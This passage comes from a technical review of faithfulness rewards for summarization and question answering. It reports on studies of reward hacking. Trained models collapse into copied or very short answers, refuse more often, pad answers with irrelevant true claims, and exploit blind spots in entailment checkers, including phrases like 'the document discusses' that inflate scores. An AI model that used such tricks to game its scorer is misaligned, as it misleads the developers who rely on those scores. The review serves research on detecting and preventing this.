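The clearest recent evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer questions using retrieved passages. They rewarded the models for the share of sentences that a MiniCheck model judged supported. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. "Copied text" is the share of words in verbatim stretches of at least five words. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

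| Training | Words per answer | Copied text (%) | Refusals (%) | Empty sentences (%) | Expected answers found (%) | Reward (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 87.1 |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 98.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 41.8 | 92.3 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 20.2 | 92.0 |
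| DPO | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 41.8 | 94.6 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 43.8 | 90.4 |

With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the responses shrank to about 14 words, most of them copied. The responses also contained far fewer of the dataset's expected short answers. With a KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. When the researchers penalized copying directly, the model declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. Copying and omission can evidently replace each other, so measuring only one can miss the problem.

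The last row shows a risk for systems that use a scorer to choose preference pairs. Pham and colleagues matched the preferred and rejected answers so that both had nearly equal amounts of copying, but copying still rose by six points.

This collapse is much worse than anything in RLEF's main results. RLEF used a KL penalty, and it started from a model that had learned to write one-sentence summaries, which left less room for shortening. Open question answering leaves more room, because an answer can be a paragraph, a phrase or a refusal.

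The results for the two Llama models are more encouraging than those for Qwen. Pham and colleagues used a separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, to measure errors only among sentences the models had worded themselves. With the ordinary reward and a KL penalty, the average error rate over five datasets fell from 17.9% to 12.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 24.9% to 16.7% for Llama 3.2. Answer length and refusals hardly changed. Copying rose by 3 and 9 points, but these error rates exclude copied sentences. Copying could therefore explain the improvement only indirectly, if the models learned to copy where they would otherwise have made mistakes.

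Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to credit only sentences that the model worded itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. They also compared individual sentences during training instead of whole answers. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate among self-worded sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators checked Llama 3.1's answers to 250 questions and found 24.8% of sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. A faithfulness reward can therefore improve what a model writes in its own words. However, the method counts a close paraphrase as original wording, and the trained models refuse to answer less often even when the passages don't contain an answer.

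These experiments tested question answering, and there appears to be no comparable test of a recent summarizer trained on a faithfulness reward. Refusals and empty sentences are easier to notice in a summary, because a summary has to convey the main content of its source, but copied sentences should have much the same advantage as in question answering.

Length alone isn't a reliable warning sign. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a model rewarded for accurate statements about the world can write a long, detailed answer that is true but barely relevant to the question. A check for shortened answers would miss this, and a check for copying could miss it too.

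Pham and colleagues cite a method by Long and colleagues (2026) that deliberately trains models to copy more from retrieved passages so that they hallucinate less. An exact quotation may be better than a paraphrase for someone checking a contract or a dosage. Copying is a problem mainly when the task calls for condensing or combining information, or when researchers present the gain from copying as better writing.

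## Whether models exploit the scorer's mistakes

Copying and omission can raise a reward even when the scorer is always right. A scorer that makes mistakes adds two problems. It may miss some kinds of error, so training does not discourage them. It may also score some faulty outputs above correct ones, so training makes those faults more common.

Take the source "The Harlow museum closed on Monday after a fire and will reopen in June", and suppose an imperfect classifier gives these probabilities:

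| Summary | Correct | Entailment probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The museum closed on Monday. | Yes | 0.90 |
| The museum closed in August. | No | 0.20 |
| The museum closed on Tuesday. | No | 0.90 |
| The document discusses how the museum closed on Tuesday. | No | 0.97 |

A policy trained on this score learns to avoid "August", but not to prefer Monday or Tuesday, because both earn the same reward. The wrong weekday is therefore a *blind spot*. The last summary is *exploitable* because it is wrong and earns more than the correct one. With the RLEF reward at α = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of producing this summary rather than the correct one by $(0.97/0.90)^9$, or about 2.

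A scorer that misses some kinds of factual error limits how much training can improve faithfulness, but its reward still tends to rise as faithfulness improves. If the policy finds scorer mistakes it can exploit, however, the reward can rise while faithfulness falls.

### Shortcuts learned from training data

An NLI classifier learns from labelled pairs, and any feature that predicts the labels in those pairs will serve, whether or not it has to do with meaning. Word overlap is one such feature. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS, a test made of pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. It covers three shortcuts, illustrated here with sentences of the same type:

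| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the words occur in the premise | The lawyer was thanked by the judge. | The lawyer thanked the judge. |
| The words form an unbroken stretch of it | The lawyer near the judge slept. | The judge slept. |
| The words form a complete clause in it | If the judge slept, the lawyer left. | The judge slept. |

Classifiers that did well on MultiNLI, including one built on BERT, labelled most pairs as entailment when the second sentence reused words from the first but did not follow from it. A summarizer rewarded by such a classifier could exploit this error by rearranging the source's words into a false claim.

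Other shortcuts don't involve the premise. Bowman and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to write a hypothesis for each label, and the workers often used words like "nobody" for contradictions and general words like "outdoors" for entailments. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple classifier reading only the hypothesis could get about two thirds of these labels right, compared with one third by guessing. A score with this flaw rewards vague, positive statements regardless of the source.

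These findings concern older classifiers. The RLEF scorer was trained on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing classifiers, so it should rely less on such shortcuts, but it may rely on others.

Large models have a different weakness as scorers. They learn many facts in training, so they may accept a detail because it is true, even though the source doesn't mention it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used claims from Wikipedia, altered versions of those claims, and articles rewritten to support the altered versions. A good judge should prefer whichever claim the given article supports.

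With the original articles, the judge scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases. With the rewritten articles, where the unsupported claim was the true one, the rate was 3.1%. That is still low, but the test was fairly easy because the rewritten article contradicted the true claim. When a summary adds a person's real job title, the article usually doesn't mention the title, so the judge has no conflicting evidence to weigh against what it learned in training.

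### Edits that checkers miss

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, looked for blind spots by making small automatic edits to sentences with known labels. They tested six checkers: three classifiers trained on MultiNLI, the entailment methods DAE and FactCC, and the question-answering scorer FEQA. They made four kinds of edit:

- Replacing a verb or adjective with its opposite, such as "commence" with "end". The result is always false.
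- Changing a number or date. Some results are false, and others are still true, as when "in October 2002" becomes "before May 2003".
- Changing a name, either to someone else's (false) or to a shorter form of the same name (true).
- Deleting a phrase or clause. The researchers treat the result as true.

Applying the edits to six collections of sentences produced 24 test sets. The table shows accuracy on the set built from sentences that ten systems wrote for CNN/Daily Mail articles.

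| Checker | Unedited (%) | Opposites (%) | Numbers (%) | Names (%) | Deletions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 79.9 | 34.2 | 23.1 | 36.1 | 88.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI | 83.3 | 17.2 | 31.0 | 34.8 | 91.8 |
| ELECTRA, trained on MultiNLI | 68.8 | 46.1 | 38.8 | 41.8 | 69.4 |
| DAE | 71.8 | 24.2 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 69.0 |
| FEQA | 77.9 | 29.4 | 42.3 | 50.2 | 69.7 |
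| FactCC | 86.1 | 13.0 | 55.2 | 86.6 | 75.1 |

FactCC was the most accurate checker on unedited sentences, but it caught only 13% of the reversed meanings. It did well on names because its training data included swapped names.

The "opposites" column contains only false sentences and the "deletions" column only true ones, so comparing them shows how well a checker tells false from true. Both checkers accepted a larger share of the false sentences than of the true ones (87% against 75% for FactCC, and 76% against 69% for DAE). The comparison is not strict, because the columns contain different edits. Still, a reward from either checker would do little to discourage a reversed verb and might discourage a harmless omission.

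The researchers also examined 140 of FactCC's mistakes on unedited sentences. In 31% of them, the summary had left out a detail. For example, FactCC rejected a sentence that shortened "Phil Rudd, the drummer for legendary hard rock band AC/DC" to "rudd". It also accepted a summary in which a Japanese court orders the restart of two nuclear reactors, although the article reports that the court halted it. About 3% of the mistakes arose because FactCC cuts off long articles. If FactCC were used as a reward, this would favour summaries of an article's opening paragraphs.

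On the more heavily reworded XSum summaries, the errors were of the opposite kind. FEQA judged 91.6% of the unedited sentences correctly but accepted only 4% of the true sentences with deletions. It apparently rejected nearly everything, which would make it useless as a reward.

Adding edited examples to the training data can fix a scorer's known blind spots. Chen and colleagues trained one version of FactCC on half the original data and another with 34,912 edited examples added. Accuracy on reversed meanings rose from 9.0% to 80.5%, while accuracy on the unedited sentences stayed almost the same, at 88.3% and 88.1%. The two versions would therefore have scored about the same on an ordinary benchmark. Existing summarizers may seldom reverse a verb, but a policy in training can move towards outputs that are rare in the benchmark.

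### Phrases that raise the score

A scorer that misses mistakes is exploitable only if some change to the text raises its score without improving faithfulness. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for such changes in six scorers: SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, QuestEval, GPT-4o-mini, and UniEval, a T5 model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about text quality.

They first tested how well simple features could predict the human labels in standard datasets by training a small network on features such as shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words and the relative length of source and summary. They called a summary "easy" if the network confidently predicted the right label, and "hard" if it confidently predicted the wrong one. All six scorers did worse on the hard summaries, with especially sharp drops for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv.

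This fits the idea that scorers use surface features but doesn't prove it. Even a perfect scorer would appear to do worse on the hard group, because wrongly labelled examples tend to end up there. Their labels often conflict with what the features predict.

In the next, more direct experiment, the researchers took summaries with known errors and compared how scores changed after a human correction and after an edit that should not affect faithfulness. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most scores about as much as correcting the error, and sometimes more. Only QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini did not show this pattern, and QuestEval's scores barely changed after the real corrections either. Harmless rewording could also lower a score. MiniCheck and UniEval often scored a summary lower when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize ... was not", although the meaning was the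 same.

Finally, they searched for phrases that would raise the score of any summary. They collected the word pairs most typical of high-scoring summaries and chose "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher, on average, than the actual summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error did. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

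Some individual summaries gained far more. The table shows four examples the researchers picked for their large effects. The last column, calculated for this report, is the average of the scores for the summary and the phrase.

| Scorer | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
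| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score equals the average of the sentence scores. The phrase raises that average as a copied sentence does, and it wouldn't raise the score if the scorer took the minimum instead. With SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the score rises more than averaging alone would explain.

None of these experiments trained a policy. They show that the exploitable errors exist, but a policy can only learn from outputs it produces. A model trained on XSum would almost never write "the document discusses", and a KL penalty would keep the phrase rare. A general-purpose chat model is more likely to produce such phrases, so the risk is probably greater with such a model.

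### Three routes to reward gaming

For what happens during training, the clearest demonstrations are in Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They describe three ways in which a scorer trained on human labels can come to reward bad outputs:

- **Annotation errors.** People mislabel a whole group of examples in the same way.
- **Natural correlations.** The labels are right, but some irrelevant feature happens to go with good outputs.
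- **Unfamiliar outputs.** The policy writes something unlike anything in the scorer's training data, so the score there is arbitrary.

The researchers used Sudoku to control these conditions exactly. The policy receives the beginning of a grid, written as a sequence of numbers, and has to complete it validly. A classifier trained on valid and invalid grids supplies the reward. Sudoku has little to do with summaries, but a program can check every output.

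In the annotation experiment, 500 of the million grids in the classifier's training data (0.05%) had a wrong label. All 500 were invalid grids labelled as valid, and they were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on a test set drawn from the same data, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7.

The policy learned to exploit this error soon after training began. About 85% of its grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of correct solutions. Its average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A model trained by likelihood on the same data, including the mislabelled grids, got 74.7% right.

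The other two routes led to similar results:

| Route | Classifier's test accuracy (%) | Flaw in the classifier | Result of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation errors | 99.3 | Accepts invalid grids ending in 7 | Fewer than 15% of grids valid |
| Natural correlations | 99.9 | Accepts grids whose last nine numbers don't repeat | 92.8% of such grids invalid |
| Unfamiliar outputs | 96.5 | Accepts 66% of invalid grids ending in 2 to 9, having only seen grids ending in 1 | Fewer than 10% of grids valid |

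A scorer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. The number of mistakes matters less than whether they share a pattern that a policy can learn. The 10 wrong labels in 100 that *TRUE* found would do little harm if they were random, but much more if annotators regularly overlooked the same thing.

Pang and colleagues designed the Sudoku tasks to fail, but they also found the problem in real data. Experts had marked the errors in a collection of Chinese-to-English translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") had no error mark. When the researchers used a scorer trained on these marks as the reward, more than three quarters of the policy's translations ended up containing an ellipsis. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another run the policy often used the word "conduct", writing, for example,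 that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". These runs included a KL penalty.

Their example closest to faithfulness used a task in which one summary must be true to several articles. The reward was a classifier trained on human faithfulness labels, with an accuracy of 79%. The shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long, but more than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Scoring these as faithful was not clearly a mistake, since an article can technically entail a two-word fragment. The problem came partly from rewarding faithfulness alone, which favours saying less, and partly from using the classifier on summaries shorter than any in its training data.

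Unfamiliar outputs may also explain the garbled summaries that made Nan and colleagues give up policy-gradient training.

### Errors that entailment training left in place

The RLEF experiments allow a rough test of whether a summarizer exploits its scorer. For 39 of the 100 articles that people rated, most raters rejected the best policy's summary. (The 56.6% attribution reported earlier averages individual answers instead of counting majorities.) In 28 of the 39, the fault was a small invented detail, typically a name, number, place or role that the article didn't mention. Five summaries contradicted the article, five contained major inventions, and the remaining one is unexplained.

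The classifier accepted most of the summaries with small inventions, including the one that made Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier was relying on its own knowledge of the world. Training may have failed to remove such inventions because the classifier missed them, or the model may have learned to produce more of them because the classifier accepted them. Comparing the classifier's judgments with the raters' before and after training helps distinguish these possibilities.

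Before training, the classifier accepted 63.9% of the summaries and raters found 27.3% supported, a gap of 37 points. After training, the figures were 94.7% and 56.6%, a gap of 38 points. If the policy had improved its reward mainly by fooling the classifier, the gap should have widened considerably.

The table breaks down these figures on the assumption that the classifier accepts every summary raters consider supported. The values in the third column are therefore minimums.

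| Summaries | Supported (%) | Unsupported but accepted (%) | Rejected by the classifier (%) | Unsupported share of accepted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 36.6 | 36.1 | 57 |
| Filtered | 31.3 | 43.2 | 25.5 | 58 |
| CLIFF | 28.3 | 39.9 | 31.8 | 58 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 39.0 | 44.2 | 16.8 | 53 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 56.6 | 38.1 | 5.3 | 40 |

With α = 0.1, training reduced the share of summaries that the classifier could recognize as bad from 36% to 5%. The share of errors it missed stayed about the same, as expected if the classifier cannot detect some kinds of error.

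The last column is also evidence against exploitation. If training had merely replaced rejected summaries with typical accepted ones, 57% of the accepted summaries would still be unsupported, and the share would be higher if the policy had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The share fell to 40%, or to 46% at most if the classifier sometimes rejects supported summaries. One possible reason is that the reward uses the classifier's probability rather than only its verdict, so an unsupported summary that scores 0.7 gets a lower reward than a supported one that scores 0.95. Another is that shorter summaries contain fewer details that could be wrong.

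A similar gap exists for human-written summaries. The classifier accepted 60% of the reference summaries in the training set, while raters found only 23.6% of their sample of test references supported. This gap of about 36 points reflects errors the classifier misses and the raters' stricter standard. It cannot come from a policy exploiting the classifier, because people wrote these summaries.

The gain on Q² is also evidence against exploitation, because exploiting mistakes specific to the entailment classifier would be less likely to raise a question-answering score.

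The evidence still has several limits:

- The classifier's percentages cover the whole test set, but the raters' cover only 100 articles. Even with Roit and colleagues' own intervals, which are probably too narrow, the change in the gap is uncertain by about 7 points either way.
- With α = 0.2 the gap was 44 points, so it did not stay constant. The filtered model's gap was almost as large, at 43 points, and it had never received a reward from the classifier.
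- The figures are totals. Training could have removed some hidden errors and added others, and Roit and colleagues sorted the errors of only the best policy.
- The results come from one classifier and one kind of summary. Training ran for a fixed 20,000 steps with a KL penalty, and a longer run or a weaker penalty might have gone differently.

It is also unclear how the risk changes with more capable policies. Pang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents were better at finding loopholes in tasks such as traffic control and a video game, and so did worse on the true goal. In the RLEF experiments, only the smallest model collapsed into very short summaries, but the larger policies also had larger anchor models, so the results don't show how a large policy would behave without a large anchor restraining it.

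### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent experiments have trained policies against newer checkers and then measured the results in another way. In the most dramatic result for source-based writing, Pham and colleagues' Qwen model collapsed into short, mostly copied answers. But the checker, MiniCheck, was usually right to accept those sentences, so the problem was more what the reward measured than how accurate the checker was.

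When Ye and colleagues trained on pairs chosen by a single scorer, AlignScore sometimes fell, possibly because the models learned that scorer's quirks. This is weak evidence, because AlignScore can change for reasons unrelated to faithfulness and nobody rated those summaries by hand. GPT-5's comparison of Jhaveri and colleagues' clinical notes suggested that factuality improved, but by less than the reward indicated.

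Clearer examples come from a neighbouring task, in which a policy answers questions from its own knowledge and a checker looks for evidence that each claim is true. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a reward whose main term is

$$\frac{S}{1 + T}$$

where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *S* the number that the evidence supports. Suppose an answer has ten claims, five of them supported. It earns 5/11, or 0.45. Adding five claims that are true but have little to do with the question raises this to 10/16, or 0.63, although the original errors are all still there.

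When the researchers rewarded only factual precision, the trained model's answers won 43.5% of comparisons with the base model's. In another version, the win rate was 36.9%, and the researchers found that general, barely relevant statements had inflated both precision and the amount of detail. Such statements can inflate these scores even if the checker judges every claim correctly. Rewarding relevance as well brought the win rate to 54.4% and still raised precision by 23.1 points.

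In an independent replication, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five methods of this type, including the one above, on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant true claims in an answer, which they describe as reward hacking. The incentive to add such claims is real, but this run doesn't show that the policy responded to it. The model retrained with the method above included them in 36% of its biographies, the lowest rate among the methods that gave long answers, where the highest was 46%. Its reward also stayed flat during training, which lasted only a tenth as long as in the original.

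Another of the five methods, FAITH, was trained with rewards for short answers. When asked for a biography, its model gave an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. Yet it had the highest precision of all, at 37.4% against 35.1%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 17.0% accurate, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model.

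Amatya and colleagues also checked 300 of the automatic verdicts by hand. Where the two annotators agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Such a checker accepts few false claims and would more often penalize true claims for which it found no evidence. However, the models that made these claims had been trained little against this checker, and its error rate could rise once a model is rewarded for passing it.

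Rewards that count how much an answer covers can fail in the opposite direction. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports reward hacking in models trained on rubrics, which list the points a good answer should include. Such a reward credits every point covered but doesn't penalize unnecessary or false material around it.

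## Constraints and added rewards that limit bad solutions

If faithfulness is the only reward, a model can score well with summaries that are too short, mostly copied or padded with irrelevant facts, or with text that fools the scorer. Developers can limit this by keeping the policy close to the anchor model, rewarding other qualities as well, or making the scorer harder to fool.

### What the KL penalty allows

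In the RLEF reward, the weight α sets the price of departing from the anchor model. Raising the entailment probability from *p* to *q* is worth a departure of up to

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{q}{p}$$

The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

| Rise in entailment probability | Largest worthwhile departure, α = 0.1 (nats) | Largest worthwhile departure, α = 0.2 (nats) |
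| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With a departure of 13.5 nats, the policy makes a summary about 757,000 times as probable as the anchor does, and with 6.0 nats, about 410 times as probable. Over a 20-word summary, the larger departure roughly doubles the probability of every word, and the smaller one raises it by about a third. The last row shows a useful side effect, which is that little further departure is worthwhile once a summary scores 0.9, so the policy gains little by finding phrases that push the score towards 1.

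Roit and colleagues varied the penalty weight α and the sampling temperature. On the XSum validation articles, weaker penalties raised entailment and coverage, lowered ROUGE and shortened the summaries. Higher temperatures also raised entailment and lowered ROUGE, perhaps because more varied samples let the policy explore further from the references. The two settings therefore need to be tuned together.

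At any given α, a lower temperature unexpectedly produced summaries with higher coverage (more of the article's words) but less entailment. This is further evidence that the classifier did not simply reward copied vocabulary.

The penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the anchor, so it preserves the anchor's faults along with its skills. Suppose the anchor is three times as likely to write "Irish Ambassador Kevin O'Malley" as plain "Kevin O'Malley", and the classifier gives both summaries 0.9. The ideal policy keeps the three-to-one ratio. If the classifier instead gave the summary with the job title 0.2, that summary would become about 250,000 times less likely than the plain one at α = 0.1. The penalty therefore preserves the errors that the classifier misses, and an anchor trained on XSum has learned many of them from the references.

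Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, likewise point out that a KL penalty does not correct the scorer's errors. They also describe a way to limit departure from the original model without further training. The model generates *n* outputs, and the one with the highest score is used. The KL divergence from the original model then cannot exceed $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 nats for 64 outputs, regardless of the scorer. However, this requires 64 generations for every summary a user requests, and the chosen summary can still have a mistakenly high score.

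### Adding rewards together

An added reward can target a particular bad solution. A reward for content discourages empty summaries, one for coherence or relevance discourages true statements that don't belong, and one for new wording discourages copying. In dialogue, Song and colleagues used a naturalness reward for this purpose, and Mesgar and colleagues used coherence and repetition terms.

*Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (2021) describes a system that summarizes several people's answers to one question. It combines an entailment reward, ROUGE as a proxy for content, and a *semantic area* reward, which measures how much of a space of meanings the summary covers. Three sentences that express different opinions should cover more of that space than three that repeat the same one. An invented opinion could also enlarge the area, so the entailment reward is needed to discourage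 it. *AnswerSumm* (2021) also pairs entailment with semantic area, and computes entailment with the max-then-average rule of Falke and colleagues.

If the designer adds such scores up, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. The table uses invented numbers to compare an average of two scores with a rule that rewards content only when faithfulness reaches 0.8.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Content | Average | Content, if faithfulness is at least 0.8 |
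| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound but brief | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| Full, with an invention | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Nearly empty | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

The average ranks the summary with the invented claim first, because its extra content outweighs the lost faithfulness. With the threshold, no amount of content can make up for the invented claim. But like any yes-or-no reward, a threshold gives no credit for progress below it, and a faithful summary that the scorer wrongly rejects gets no reward.

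### Ranking by two scores

Dixit, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization without Sacrificing Summary Quality*, avoid weights altogether. Their method, EFACTSUM, trains on ranked candidates with the same contrastive loss that Chern and colleagues used. It builds the ranking in four steps:

1. Existing summarizers write six candidates for each article.
2. FactCC sorts the candidates into faithful and unfaithful. The researchers drop any article without at least two of each.
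3. From the faithful group they keep the candidates with the highest ROUGE scores, and from the unfaithful group the same number with the lowest.
4. The summarizer learns to give the faithful candidates higher probabilities than the unfaithful ones.

The third step tends to remove unfaithful candidates with high ROUGE scores and faithful candidates with low ones, because both would give training conflicting signals. The table shows the results on XSum, including versions without parts of this selection.

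| Model | ROUGE-L | FactCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PEGASUS, the starting summarizer | 39.26 | 24.33 |
| All candidates ranked by FactCC | 38.32 | 26.38 |
| Balanced groups, chosen by FactCC alone | 38.34 | 29.83 |
| Full method | 39.45 | 30.48 |

Ranking by faithfulness alone lowered ROUGE-L by about a point, and adding ROUGE to the selection recovered the loss without reducing the FactCC gain. On CNN/Daily Mail, FactCC rose from 49.07 to 60.74 and ROUGE-L from 39.41 to 40.92. Coverage was lower than for the other summarizers, so copying is unlikely to explain the FactCC gain.

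The gain in faithfulness is less certain. The ranking came from FactCC, which misses many errors, such as reversed verbs. The error score from DAE, which was not used in training, barely changed on XSum (0.426 to 0.417) but fell on CNN/Daily Mail (0.049 to 0.041).

The published examples also show what ROUGE fails to prevent. The original summarizer generated the false claim that Goldman Sachs would no longer hold face-to-face interviews with students applying for analyst jobs, when second-round interviews would stay in person. The new summary says only that the bank "is changing the way it hires students". In another example, both models generated the claim that migrant arrivals on Lesbos had halved, although the article reports a fall from more than 5,000 a day to four. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work on numerical errors. Their training took three times as long as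 ordinary fine-tuning, not counting the time to generate and score candidates.

### Correct answers with unsupported reasons

When a model answers questions from documents, developers often reward correct answers because they are easy to check. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) found that this reward can make the model's explanations less faithful. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search medical guidelines and research abstracts, summarize the evidence with a citation for each claim, and then answer.

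In one example, the model trained only for correct answers recommended the right diabetes drugs. It then claimed from memory that one of them had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% was the reduction in deaths from cardiovascular causes. The response still earned the full reward because the recommendation was correct.

The remedy uses an entailment scorer, a DeBERTa classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on general, scientific and medical sentence pairs and then kept fixed. It checks each claim against the passages that the claim cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness reward $r_f$ is their average. If any claim falls short, $r_f$ is −0.5. Apart from two smaller terms that discourage irrelevant and excessive searches, the reward is

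$$R = r_{acc}\cdot \mathbb{1}[r_f > 0] + 0.5\,r_f$$

where $r_{acc}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The middle factor, the *gate*, is 1 if the claims pass and 0 if they don't.

| Answer | Claims | Reward without the gate | Reward with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | One unsupported | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | All supported, average 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correct | All supported, average 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

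Without the gate, the reward for a correct answer exceeds the reward lost to an unsupported claim. The experiments show how much difference the gate makes. "Fabricated" claims are those that cite nothing or cite passages that don't support them, as judged by GPT-5.5. The last column shows how well the claims match those physicians wrote for the same questions.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Fabricated claims (%) | Match with physicians (F1) |
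| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Faithfulness reward, no gate | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |
| Faithfulness reward with gate | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

Rewarding correct answers alone nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. The faithfulness reward brought that share below its original level without reducing accuracy, and the gate accounted for a good part of the improvement. A KL penalty tied the policy to a supervised model trained on examples that had passed an entailment check, but the penalty's weight was only 0.001, which was evidently too low to give much protection against fabrication.

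Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and judged 29.9% of the answer-only model's claims unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the full model's. The large difference is convincing, but it is puzzling that the physicians' rates closely match GPT-5.5's overall rates. The researchers deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 considered fabricated, which should have raised the physicians' rates.

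Chen, Zhang and Cai looked for signs that the policy was gaming the reward. The policy's sentences named slightly more medical terms than those of the answer-only model (2.3 against 2.1), so they had not become vaguer. Word overlap with the evidence rose a little, from 0.31 after supervised training to 0.34. Doubling the weight of the faithfulness reward improved the match with physicians to 86.2, but the model began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.1%. The method also worked with two other entailment classifiers, with F1 scores of 79.5 and 80.8.

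Relying on evidence lowers accuracy when the search fails. With the retrieved text removed, the full model answered 54.6% of questions correctly, while the answer-only model answered 67.8% correctly from memory.

### Rewards for single reasoning steps

The same problem arises in the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies small reasoning models that answer questions about a given passage. Training one of these models only for correct answers made its answers more faithful to the passage but its reasoning less faithful.

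FaithRL scores every sentence of the reasoning with HHEM-2.1, a hallucination classifier that checks whether the passage supports the sentence. If the final answer is wrong, every word of the reasoning gets −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one gets −1.

Step rewards encourage a new kind of padding, because a sentence that repeats an earlier one is just as well supported. The researchers therefore compare each sentence with those before it. When a supported sentence means nearly the same as an earlier one, its reward drops by 0.2, and by another 0.2 for each further repeat, so the first repeat earns 0.8 and the fifth and later repeats earn nothing. The researchers also penalize repeated word sequences.

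FaithRL also has the policy generate a new continuation from the point just before any sentence that HHEM-2.1 rejects. The two versions share the text up to that point, so any difference in reward applies only to the text after it.

The table gives averages over five datasets for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A language model judged whether the passage supported each answer.

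| Training | Faithful answers (%) | Accuracy (word F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Without the penalty for repeated meaning | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Without the penalty for repeated words | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| Without resampling | 67.2 | 54.3 |

Without resampling, the sentence rewards and penalties barely changed answer faithfulness, so most of the gain in faithfulness depends on showing the policy a better continuation. The answer-only model is a weak comparison because training it for correct answers lowered its accuracy.

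On news questions that the model answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Qwen3-32B judged whether sentences were supported, rather than the classifier that supplied the reward. For a Qwen3 model of similar size, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.4%.

### Detail and relevance in long answers

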